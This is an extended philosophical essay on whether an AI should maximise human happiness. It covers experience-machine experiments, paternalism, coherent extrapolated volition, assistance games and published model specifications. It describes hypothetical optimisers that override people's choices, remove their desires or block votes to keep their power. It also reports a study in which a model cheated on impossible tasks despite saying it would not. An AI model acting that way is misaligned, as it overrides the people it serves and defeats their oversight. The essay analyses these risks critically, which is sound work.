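Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment that Nozick published in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version. In it, a machine can give people any experiences they like for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace or loving someone who loves them back. They will forget connecting to it. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

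Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world made by other people.

If wellbeing depended only on how life feels, it would be hard to explain why someone would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Nozick's supporters conclude that contact with reality is good for people in itself, because this seems the best explanation of why they want it. The encyclopedia mentions a list of 28 scholars who wrote that the argument succeeds. A hedonist can answer the argument by finding a better explanation, and experiments have suggested several.

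### What people choose when the question changes

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suggested that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. He reversed the question and asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, another third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

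The bias favours the machine when the question is reversed. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) tried to remove the bias from both sides by asking people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Boris now had to choose one permanently. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

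In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) again asked people about themselves, offering them a permanent place in a machine that was much more enjoyable than ordinary life. He told a second group that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines.

| Question | People asked | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
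| Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| A permanent place in a machine | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that one student's answer changes a result by about four percentage points, which makes the difference between 46 and 50 percent meaningless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 percent who chose to leave for a prison cell, but that result is poor evidence of bias because people have good reasons to avoid prison. The other two groups are more informative. About half of these students would have stayed in the machine, compared with the 16 percent who would have accepted Nozick's offer.

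Status quo bias explains only part of the difference of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's offer and the first story about Boris. Weijers attributed 12 points to it, another 12 to asking about a stranger, and 16 to removing distractions from the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's offer in the 2014 study ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, which Nozick had ruled out. Another 9 percent said roughly that it would be depressing to come out every two years, as the 1974 version requires. A hedonist could refuse for the same reason.

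People also found the offer more attractive when they would not be leaving anyone behind, so they evidently valued reality largely for the other people in it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but the people they meet there are real. A happiness optimiser that put everyone in separate machines would remove this reason for staying in reality, because nobody else would be left there.

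Rowland argues that none of this supports hedonism. Someone can value reality for its own sake and still think that a lot of pleasure matters more. Such a person would send Boris to the machine if it made him much happier and to reality if his happiness would be the same in both, and most of the answers fit this pattern. Critics object that Rowland's participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. However, he had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said the choice made no difference.

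A more serious objection is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality in this version. Even someone who was 99 percent sure of hedonism would choose reality in case it mattered. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it. Weijers had concluded from his own 2014 study that the fairer story gave no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

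The form of the offer also affects the answers. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave similar pleasure, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in contact with the real world. Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides pure pleasure. Only 5.3 percent thought it was a good future that people should want to achieve. Their answers may reflect moral disapproval as well as views about wellbeing, which makes them weaker evidence against hedonism. But of the scenarios in these studies, Inglis's is the closest to what a happiness optimiser might do.

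Participants in the other studies were judging what someone should choose. The 68 percent who thought they should accept a place in a machine were not saying that anyone should force the other 32 percent into one. De Brigard's results also suggest that an AI could put people in machines against their will, ask them later whether they wanted to leave, and find that many preferred to stay. Their answers might show only that they had become used to life in the machine.

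### Whether happiness is the only reason

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told Stock that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

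He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he takes a painkiller for a headache while writing, he values the relief both for its own sake and because it lets him keep writing. To reduce every value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that counts in every decision, not just that it plays some part, or even the largest part.

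Yudkowsky does not think things have value apart from people's experience of them. He would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room where nobody saw them. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He also cares whether people reached a happy state through their own efforts or an outside power arranged it for them, even if they never found out.

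One commenter replied with a traditional hedonist argument that if someone keeps asking Yudkowsky why he values discovery, his last reason must be that it makes him happy. The commenter admitted that this was a convention about words. If "happiness" just names whatever reason comes last, Yudkowsky gets it by refusing the pill, so hedonism no longer recommends taking it. An AI that needed to measure happiness also couldn't use this definition.

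Hedonists have a better answer. They can separate what a person wants from what is good for that person. A dying man may want his daughter to finish her degree, although he will never know whether she does. He cares about her success while he is alive, but it is hard to see how it could benefit him once he is dead. Similarly, Yudkowsky may want to make real discoveries and yet be no better off for making them.

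This may save hedonism as a theory of wellbeing, but it does less to defend an AI that maximises happiness. Yudkowsky was describing the future he would choose, and people can reasonably choose a future partly for things other than their own wellbeing. An AI that counted only happiness would disregard the dying man's hope for his daughter, even if hedonists are right that fulfilling it cannot benefit him.

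### When people may interfere for someone's own good

John Stuart Mill thought pleasure was the only thing good in itself, but he also thought society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. A follower of Mill could therefore agree with the AI that the widow would be happier in the flat and still deny that it had any right to move her.

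Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is that interference usually makes people worse off, because they know their own interests better than officials do. This creates a presumption against interfering, but a superintelligence might have enough information to overturn it. The second is that choosing for oneself has value whether or not one chooses well. A right to refuse help from an AI that knows better would have to rest on this second argument.

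Even this argument allows some interference. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Dworkin thinks paternalism may be justified when it improves a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. An AI could appeal to this view to justify treating someone's addiction, but not to justify removing a considered wish because it was hard to satisfy.

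Soft paternalism is interference meant to make sure that people are acting knowingly and voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back. If he understands the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might still hold him back for his own good. The widow knows about the flat and about her own loneliness, so a soft paternalist would leave her in her house.

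In a 2013 book, the philosopher Sarah Conly defended coercive paternalism because people make predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals, such as underestimating risks or giving too much weight to the present. She thinks the state may therefore ban cigarettes, since most smokers want a long and healthy life more than they want to smoke. She would allow a ban only if the behaviour works against people's own long-term goals and the ban is effective, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to stop the behaviour. Conly does not want the state to choose people's goals for them. Her argument therefore does not justify moving the widow if she wants to live in her own house for its own sake, and not as a mistaken way of becoming happy.

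London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply similar ideas to AI systems. They describe two friends talking on an underground platform. One of them is going uptown but absent-mindedly boards a downtown train, and the other drags him off before the doors close. He is annoyed until he learns why. London and Heidari think that overriding a competent adult in this way is justified only under four conditions:

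1. The person interfering knows what the other would choose after careful and well-informed thought about their own goals and values.
2. The other person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
3. There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
4. The interference does not burden them more than the risk it protects them from.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions, though he would fail the last if he stopped the whole train or injured the other man. Paternalism that fails any one of them is unjustified. The AI that moves the widow fails the second condition if she already knows the relevant facts. If she doesn't, it fails the third, because it has plenty of time to tell her. A superintelligence able to speak to anyone at any moment could rarely say, as the friend can, that it had no time to tell the person first.

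London and Heidari also give a formal test that does not require putting everything a person values on one scale. They compare the lives open to a person according to several of that person's own values. A life is maximal if no other available life is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. They consider an action permissible only if, for each maximal life open to the person before the action, a life at least as good in every respect is still open afterward.

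In the earlier example, the house gave the widow 5 units of happiness and 9 of independence, while the flat gave her 8 and 3. Each life is better in one respect, so both are maximal. If the AI takes away the house, no remaining option gives her 9 units of independence, so the action fails the test however happy she is in the flat. If the AI instead arranges enough company at home to raise her happiness there to 8, she has 8 units of happiness and 9 of independence, which is at least as good as either original life in both respects. The test treats a person's values as fixed, so it does not cover an AI that changes them.

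### Children, patients and seat belts

People accept a good deal of paternalism from parents, doctors and governments, and a defender of the happiness optimiser could say that it only extends this practice. But the optimiser's power differs from theirs in who can revoke it, how far it reaches and whether it ends.

| Power | Who can revoke it | How far it reaches | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
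| Parents over a child | Courts | Most of the child's life | When the child grows up |
| Doctors over a patient who cannot decide | Courts, or the patient after recovering | Medical treatment | When the patient can decide again |
| The state over drivers, through seat-belt laws | Legislators, and the voters who elect them | One small act on each journey | When legislators repeal the law |
| A happiness optimiser over everyone | Nobody, once it is powerful enough | Anything that affects happiness | Never |

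Parents have the widest power of the three human examples, but most use it to prepare their children to live independently. A happiness optimiser would have no reason to prepare people for independence unless independent people were happier. It might prefer to keep people dependent if it could look after them better than they could look after themselves.

Doctors and relatives sometimes decide for patients who will never recover, such as people with advanced dementia, so power over someone can be legitimate even if it lasts for the rest of that person's life. But London and Heidari point out that these decision-makers should use substituted judgment, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen, given the patient's goals and values. A daughter who knows that her unconscious father would have refused an operation should refuse it for him, even if she thinks he would enjoy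 the extra years. An AI that sought only his happiness would choose the operation if it expected him to enjoy those years.

Seat-belt laws are a better analogy for the optimiser, because they apply to competent adults, including some who understand the risks and would still rather not wear a belt. These laws impose very little on drivers and save many lives. They also leave drivers free to resent the belt and campaign against it, whereas an AI could remove both people's complaints and their wish to complain.

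Most of these objections would be much weaker if designers gave an AI a power more like a seat-belt law, covering one small matter and lapsing every year unless voters renewed it. But an AI that optimised only for happiness would not willingly accept such terms, because it would have a reason to stop the vote whenever it predicted that people would be less happy if the power lapsed.

People can also ask a machine to restrict them. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software before going out drinking to stop themselves from sending embarrassing messages. They think this is permissible because the person asks for it, expects the specific behaviour it prevents, and keeps the restriction limited in time and extent. Someone could similarly ask an AI to enforce a year of sobriety. A request for permanent happiness on the AI's terms would be much harder to justify, because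 the person could never withdraw it.

### Whether a kind AI would still be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would not be free in that position, however kind the computers were. He draws on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, who thinks that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing obliges the stronger party to consider the other's interests and opinions. On this view, a dog with the run of the house is still dominated, because its owner can take that freedom away.

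Sparrow argues that a kind AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only in people's interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. People are free under a government only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. He thinks they could do neither effectively with a superintelligence, even one that asked for their opinions and usually followed them.

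Designers might try to build an AI that could never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that such an AI tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom. But he doubts that anyone could impose this restriction on a superintelligence, and he adds that fixing its motives would make any mistake about people's interests permanent.

Sparrow's argument applies to much more than the happiness optimiser. He would say that a superintelligence that always respected refusals dominated people too, because it would still be strong enough to ignore them. Many people would still much prefer to live under that AI, because they care about what it does as well as what it could do. They are also already at the mercy of armies and large companies, and a powerful AI might protect them from both. A happiness optimiser would actually interfere with people, as well as having the power to do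 so.

Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to see the prospect as a threat rather than a possible benefit of AI.

### Choices that people cannot understand

London and Heidari's third condition assumes that people could usually understand the facts if someone told them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers an AI so far ahead of humans that this is no longer true. In a series of short memoirs, he imagines humans who serve ants.

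In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside an ant colony and then kill it, usually before it eats many ants. The ants could never have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another memoir, the humans can only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies.

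The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, such as whether some would like to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer is not sure the question is meaningful, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature. He suggests that the Council might give up and maximise something like the ants' pleasure minus their pain. That decision would reflect the Council's idea of what is good for ants more than what the ants want.

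If people have no opinion about an option because they cannot understand it, a superintelligence that wants to help them has to find another basis for deciding, and it might turn to their happiness. Asking for their consent would not help much, since they would not know what they were consenting to.

But unlike ants, people can have wishes about how others make decisions for them, even when they do not understand the decisions. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can clearly refuse every operation that nobody has explained to her. People could likewise tell an AI not to change their minds without permission, or to leave things as they are when it cannot explain the alternative. They would lose some benefits, just as the ants lose their colonies when the humans are allowed only to give them information. Conitzer himself says that people might decide to settle for such limits, as long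 as they acknowledge what they are giving up.

### A happy pet and a dead human

An unsigned forum post, *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*, argues that it is better to be the happy pet of a kind but controlling AI than to be dead. It assumes that people know how to build AIs that care about humans enough to keep them as pets, but not AIs that care more than that. Once such AIs are in charge, the best alternative to being a pet might be dying, or living wild in a nature reserve that the AIs run. The post adds that many people already depend on others and that their lives have value.

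The comparison is convincing for someone who already exists and would enjoy the life offered. All three theories of wellbeing can support it, because the pet has far more happiness than a dead person, can fulfil many desires, and may have friends and knowledge even without much autonomy. Someone who values independence above everything else might disagree, and should presumably be free to refuse, but few people would want an AI to kill everyone instead.

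However, the happy world might only delay extinction if the optimiser's aggregation rule led it to prevent births. The existing people would still be much better off than if the AI had killed them, but unless it kept them alive indefinitely, both futures would eventually have no people.

While people can still decide what to build, they have other choices besides being pets and being dead. Suppose that on some scale extinction is worth 0, a happy world under an optimiser 40, and a world where people are happy and the AI respects their refusals 100. If *p* is the chance of successfully building the optimiser, *q* is the chance of successfully building the more respectful AI, and every failure leads to extinction, then

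value of aiming for the optimiser = 40*p*

value of aiming for the respectful AI = 100*q*

The optimiser is the better target only if the chance of building it, *p*, is more than two and a half times the chance of building the respectful AI, *q*. If *q* is 20 percent, for example, *p* must be above 50 percent.

The problems of measuring happiness and adding it up suggest that it would be hard to specify. An AI that accepted people's refusals would also be difficult to build, but people could at least object to some of its mistakes.

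Designers could also wait. The forum post considers an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence while researchers look for better methods. It says the treaty could be the right choice if it led to AIs that cared more about people, but the wrong one if it raised the risk of extinction without making AI safer. On the same scale, if a delay raised the chance of building the respectful AI from 20 to 40 percent but added a 10 percent risk of extinction in the meantime, the expected value would rise from 20 to 36. The delay would be worthwhile as long as the added risk stayed below 50 percent.

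## Other ways to specify what an AI should aim at

An AI that accepts people's refusals still needs something to aim at when nobody has refused anything. The main proposals differ on what it should do in the following case. Suppose a couple want a child, and an AI that knows them well correctly predicts that their happiness over the next twenty years will average 6 out of 10 without a child and 5 with one. The couple would love the child, who would have a good life. A happiness optimiser that counted only the couple's happiness would try to prevent the birth, preferably by removing their desire for a child.

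### Granting every wish

The opposite extreme is an AI that does whatever people ask. It would help the couple have their child regardless of its forecast. But it would have to grant other people's wishes too, including a jealous brother's wish that the couple stay childless. It would also take each wish literally. If the couple asked for a baby that never cried, it might give them one that was unable to cry.

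In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a tiny share of the universe's resources on it. They describe seven ways this could turn out:

- The AI grants any wish without safeguards, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and limits the energy each wish can use. All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives.
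- It builds a small world that satisfies people's spite and vengefulness along with their love, including wishes they would have outgrown.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but steers the changes towards its own odd preferences.
- It counts all living things almost equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.
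- It copies human minds into a simulation and leaves them alone there, and the first to master the simulation become its permanent dictators.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and they doubt that an AI would acquire such a preference. Only the first three are problems with wish-granting itself. Very few malicious people could cause the first. If one person in a billion wished for everyone's death in a given year, a population of eight billion would produce eight such wishes. The last four depend on what the AI takes "free", "people" and "want" to mean, so they would also affect a more careful design.

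Forbidding any wish that affects other people without their consent would stop the jealous brother, but it would also stop the couple, because a wish for a child affects the child, who cannot consent.

### What people would want if they knew more

Giving people what they ask for can also fail to help them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

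The couple are like Fred if they want a child only because they expect it to make them happier. In that case, the AI can show them the forecast, and they will probably change their minds. But if they want to raise a child for its own sake, the forecast does not show that they would fail to get what they want.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, wherever the resulting wishes agree. He used three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation:

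- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is. The couple might go on wanting a child if they moved near their parents, and lose interest if they stayed where they are.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. They might regret having a child if they had one, and regret being childless if they did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to them as they are now.

Yudkowsky thought that only short distances are safe between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in one another's lives for the other person's good. He did not extend this rule to a superintelligence. He thought a genie would be little better than a murderer if it warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it because Fred insisted.

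Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Such caution usually protects people from an overconfident AI. But it could work against the couple, because if their wiser selves warn that they will regret having the child, the AI would be less cautious about preventing the birth.

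Under this proposal, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, not just the couple's, and give more weight to strong, settled ones. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. For instance, if the strengths were 10 and 1, multiplying by the percentages would give totals of 100 and 60. So if most people mildly thought that couples should avoid having children who would make them less happy, but a minority felt very strongly that no machine should decide this, the minority could prevail.

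Nobody knows how to compute such an extrapolation. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a procedure an extrapolation does not make it one, since someone could give that name to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves. Gloor's objection to Metzinger's AI also applies, because the conflicts within one mind can be resolved in many ways, and each may lead to a different wish. Yudkowsky's answer was that when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. That would help if the AI could recognise its own confusion, but it would not prevent a confident mistake. If the AI told the couple that wiser versions of themselves did not want the child, they could not check the claim.

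Yudkowsky and Soares still think pointing an AI at what people are trying to do, instead of listing everything they value, could work in principle. They consider this far beyond current methods and care more about building an AI that lets people correct its mistakes.

### Learning from what people do

In an assistance game, the AI starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the idea for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had given it a mathematical form three years earlier. A person and a machine play as a team and receive the same reward,

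r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ. The machine has a reason to watch, listen and ask, and the person has a reason to teach it. The off-switch game is a small version of this.

In the couple's case, suppose the AI thinks that having a child is worth either 3 points of happiness to them or only half a point, and that it is 90 percent sure of the lower figure. Its estimate is 0.75 points, less than the one point of happiness they would lose by having a child, so it advises against it. The couple study the forecast and start fertility treatment anyway. If 60 percent of couples who value a child highly would do this, but only 5 percent of the others, the chance that this couple value a child highly rises to about 57 percent. The AI's estimate then rises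 to about 1.9 points, so the AI helps them.

A happiness optimiser would give a child no value beyond its effect on happiness, and nothing the couple did could change that. An assistance game avoids this mistake only if its model can represent whatever the couple care about. It also needs assumptions about why people act as they do, because one partner may be going through the treatment just to please the other and would behave at the clinic as if they wanted a child themselves.

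The design is harder to apply when the AI serves more than one person. If one partner wants a child and the other does not, the AI needs a rule for combining their wishes, which raises the difficulties of aggregation again. The child does not exist yet, so it cannot take part in the game. Becoming parents may also change what the couple want, as becoming a poet would change Derek, but the basic model assumes that θ stays the same.

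### Happiness within fixed limits

Designers could also keep happiness as the goal and forbid certain ways of pursuing it. The AI would choose the action with the highest expected happiness among those that violate nobody's rights. If these rights included freedom from any unwanted change to one's body or mind and freedom to have children, the AI could not sterilise the couple or erase their longing.

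The AI would still be trying to increase their happiness, though, and would still see fewer births as a way to do so. It could fill their evenings with enjoyable distractions, direct new housing towards people without children, or let the waiting list at the fertility clinic grow. After each new prohibition, it would look for the next easiest method, as with Bostrom's successive attempts to repair the goal "Make us smile". Rights that only restrain an AI are also weak protection once it runs most services. If the couple cannot conceive without treatment, the AI can prevent the birth by doing nothing, so they also need a right to its help.

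Vetoes raise the opposite problem. If everyone could veto any action that affected them, very little would happen. Suppose an action affects a thousand people, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of allowing it. The chance that all of them would allow it is about one in 23,000. A neighbour who disliked noise could stop the couple from having a baby. A workable system therefore has to divide decisions among people, so that the couple, not the neighbour, decide whether to have a child.

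Somebody has to draw those boundaries, and people disagree about them. But people can read a list of rights, argue about it and notice when an AI violates one, which is much harder with a formula for happiness or an extrapolated wish. The arrangement also works better the less incentive the AI has to get around it, so it would suit a system with modest goals better than one trying to make people as happy as possible.

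### The case for a wellbeing function

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, views happiness as a target more favourably in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. In the section *Happiness*, he argues that people often choose badly for themselves, for example by putting off important work, overeating or drinking to escape their problems. They also have little control over some things that affect them, such as the character of the people around them or what their neighbours earn. An AI could help if it had a general wellbeing function, which gives each possible action a score for its effect on people.

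Researchers have built limited versions of this. They trained one model to rank video clips by how pleasant people found them, and another to score written scenarios. The second model gave a score of −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a train hits one person, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone and letting the train hit three.

The textbook's best argument for such a function is the case of a ten-year-old girl who asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. It had found the idea online and could not judge what would happen to her. A wellbeing function gives touching the prongs a score of −6, so an assistant using it could have rejected the suggestion.

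Hendrycks does not need to make the function the AI's only goal for this to work. He describes an "artificial conscience", a separate model that checks the actions an AI is considering. If an action would take someone's wellbeing below a threshold, the conscience subtracts a penalty from the action's value:

adjusted value = task value − penalty, if predicted wellbeing is below the threshold

With a threshold of −5, an AI would avoid the electric shock but help the couple, since a fall from 6 to 5 leaves them far above the threshold. This kind of conscience gives the AI no reason to make contented people happier, so it has no reason to remove the couple's longing. It could still fail them if the AI predicted that one partner would become severely depressed after the birth. The score might then drop below the threshold, and the AI would withhold help even if both partners knew about the risk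 and accepted it.

The scores also come from annotators who read or watched short scenes. A description of a baby screaming at three in the morning would presumably get a low score, which would reflect little of what the child meant to its parents twenty years later. Hendrycks admits that a full function would have to specify how to weigh short-term pain against later happiness and how much to count people in the future. It would also have to cover an enormous number of moments, since a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking ones if each lasts about three seconds.

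He recognises that an AI which maximised pleasure might resort to electrodes, and considers a list of objective goods instead. He writes that if the list includes autonomy, people should rarely if ever conclude that imposing an experience on someone would improve their life. But he also finds it unclear whether the list still contains anything besides autonomy and happiness if a good counts only when the person has chosen it and enjoys it.

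The textbook also suggests a less ambitious approach, in which AI improves particular things that tend to make people happier, such as health care, literacy and work. This may be the best approach for the couple. If a child would make them less happy mainly because of the cost and lost sleep, the AI could arrange cheap child care and a few quiet nights a week. Glass and colleagues' comparison of 22 countries suggests that such help matters a great deal.

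### Instructions, interests and values

These proposals differ partly in how much of a person's thinking they try to capture. The philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind distinguished six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). An AI would treat the couple differently depending on which target it had.

| Target | What the AI does for the couple |
|---|---|
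| Instructions | Books the clinic they name |
| Expressed intentions | Understands that they want a family, and finds a clinic that suits them |
| Revealed preferences | Infers what they want from how they live, and may take years of travel and late nights as evidence against a child |
| Informed preferences | Works out whether they would still want a child if they fully understood the forecast |
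| Interests | Does what is best for them, and discourages the birth if happiness is all that counts |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, which may include letting them decide |

Instructions are easy to observe but can be careless, and revealed preferences show what people do, which can differ from what they care about. Interests seem a firmer standard, but using them requires choosing a theory of wellbeing, and philosophers disagree about which is right. A person's wishes and interests can also conflict with what is owed to others. If the couple asked the AI to forge their medical records to get treatment sooner, the forgery might suit both their wishes and interests, but it would be unfair to everyone else on the waiting list.

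Gabriel therefore favoured values. He thought designers needed principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they didn't have to discover the true morality first. He considered three ways of finding such principles. One was to look for ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights. Another was to choose rules as Rawls proposed, without knowing one's own place in society. The third was to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

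Human rights protect the couple well, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to found a family. Someone choosing from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would probably protect them too, since anyone might turn out to be one of the partners. It is unclear, though, whether people who may never be born should take part in that choice. Voting is less reliable, because a majority could decide that unhappy parents were a burden on others. Fair procedures can lead to different results, so designers still have to choose among them.

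### Standards for social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, criticises the reliance on preferences more broadly. It rejects three assumptions that researchers often make, namely that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that AI should do the same on people's behalf. A preference ranks one outcome above another but leaves out the reasons, and some values may be impossible to rank on one scale. The couple, for example, may have no fixed rate at which they would exchange sleep for a daughter.

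Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. Human professions already work roughly like this. People in different professions could know the same forecast of a couple's happiness and use it differently. A fertility nurse explains the risks of treatment but does not try to talk the couple out of parenthood, even if she thinks they would be happier travelling. A financial adviser can tell them what a child will cost. A counsellor might ask each partner privately whether they really want a child.

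An AI in the nurse's role would help the couple without first calculating what was best for them. This approach also doesn't require a single goal for all AI systems, because different systems could serve different purposes under different rules. People could judge whether the AI was doing its job, much as they judge a nurse.

Agreed standards can still be bad. Some doctors have refused to sterilise young women who did not want children because they were sure the women would change their minds, and an AI that did the same would be following the norms of its role. Standards also depend on who negotiates them. And no profession is a model for a superintelligence that could run the clinic, the bank and the housing market at once, and so affect the couple's choice through all three. The approach suits a world of many limited systems better than a world with one very powerful system.

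### What developers tell their models

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and those rules mix several of these proposals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, partly out of respect for human autonomy. This rules out a happiness optimiser, because a model that set out to improve people's lives on its own initiative would break the rules.

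OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms, which resembles what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed.

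*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage most relevant to the couple. OpenAI warns there that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails people in cases they did not anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI wants its models to raise considerations that people may have overlooked and to help them reflect, but not to treat a predicted decision as one they have already made.

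OpenAI accepts part of the case for extrapolated volition here, since the model should consider what people might think after reflection. But the people have to do the reflecting themselves. A model that followed the rule could tell the couple about the forecast, and would help them if they still wanted a child. OpenAI also notes that a choice that seems harder in the moment may serve someone's deeper commitments, and many parents would describe having a child that way.

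Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people and then letting them be idiots. He found the revision broadly similar to the previous version, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He also regretted that OpenAI had removed sections telling models to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI described the deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks love is more than a matter of style. Hibbard had proposed it in 2001 as a machine's most important safeguard.

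A different kind of document, *Claude's Constitution*, is central to how Anthropic trains its model Claude and is the final authority on the character the company wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy.

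Both companies would therefore have a model advise the couple and then leave the choice to them. To bring this about, OpenAI relies mainly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, as Mowshowitz points out. Rules are easier to check, but good character may work better in cases nobody foresaw. But a model that cares about the couple's flourishing has a motive to keep pressing them if it thinks they are wrong, and then only its respect for their autonomy holds it back.

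Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut when the researchers asked what it would do, but cheated in most of its attempts at the impossible tasks.

### Training models to help people flourish

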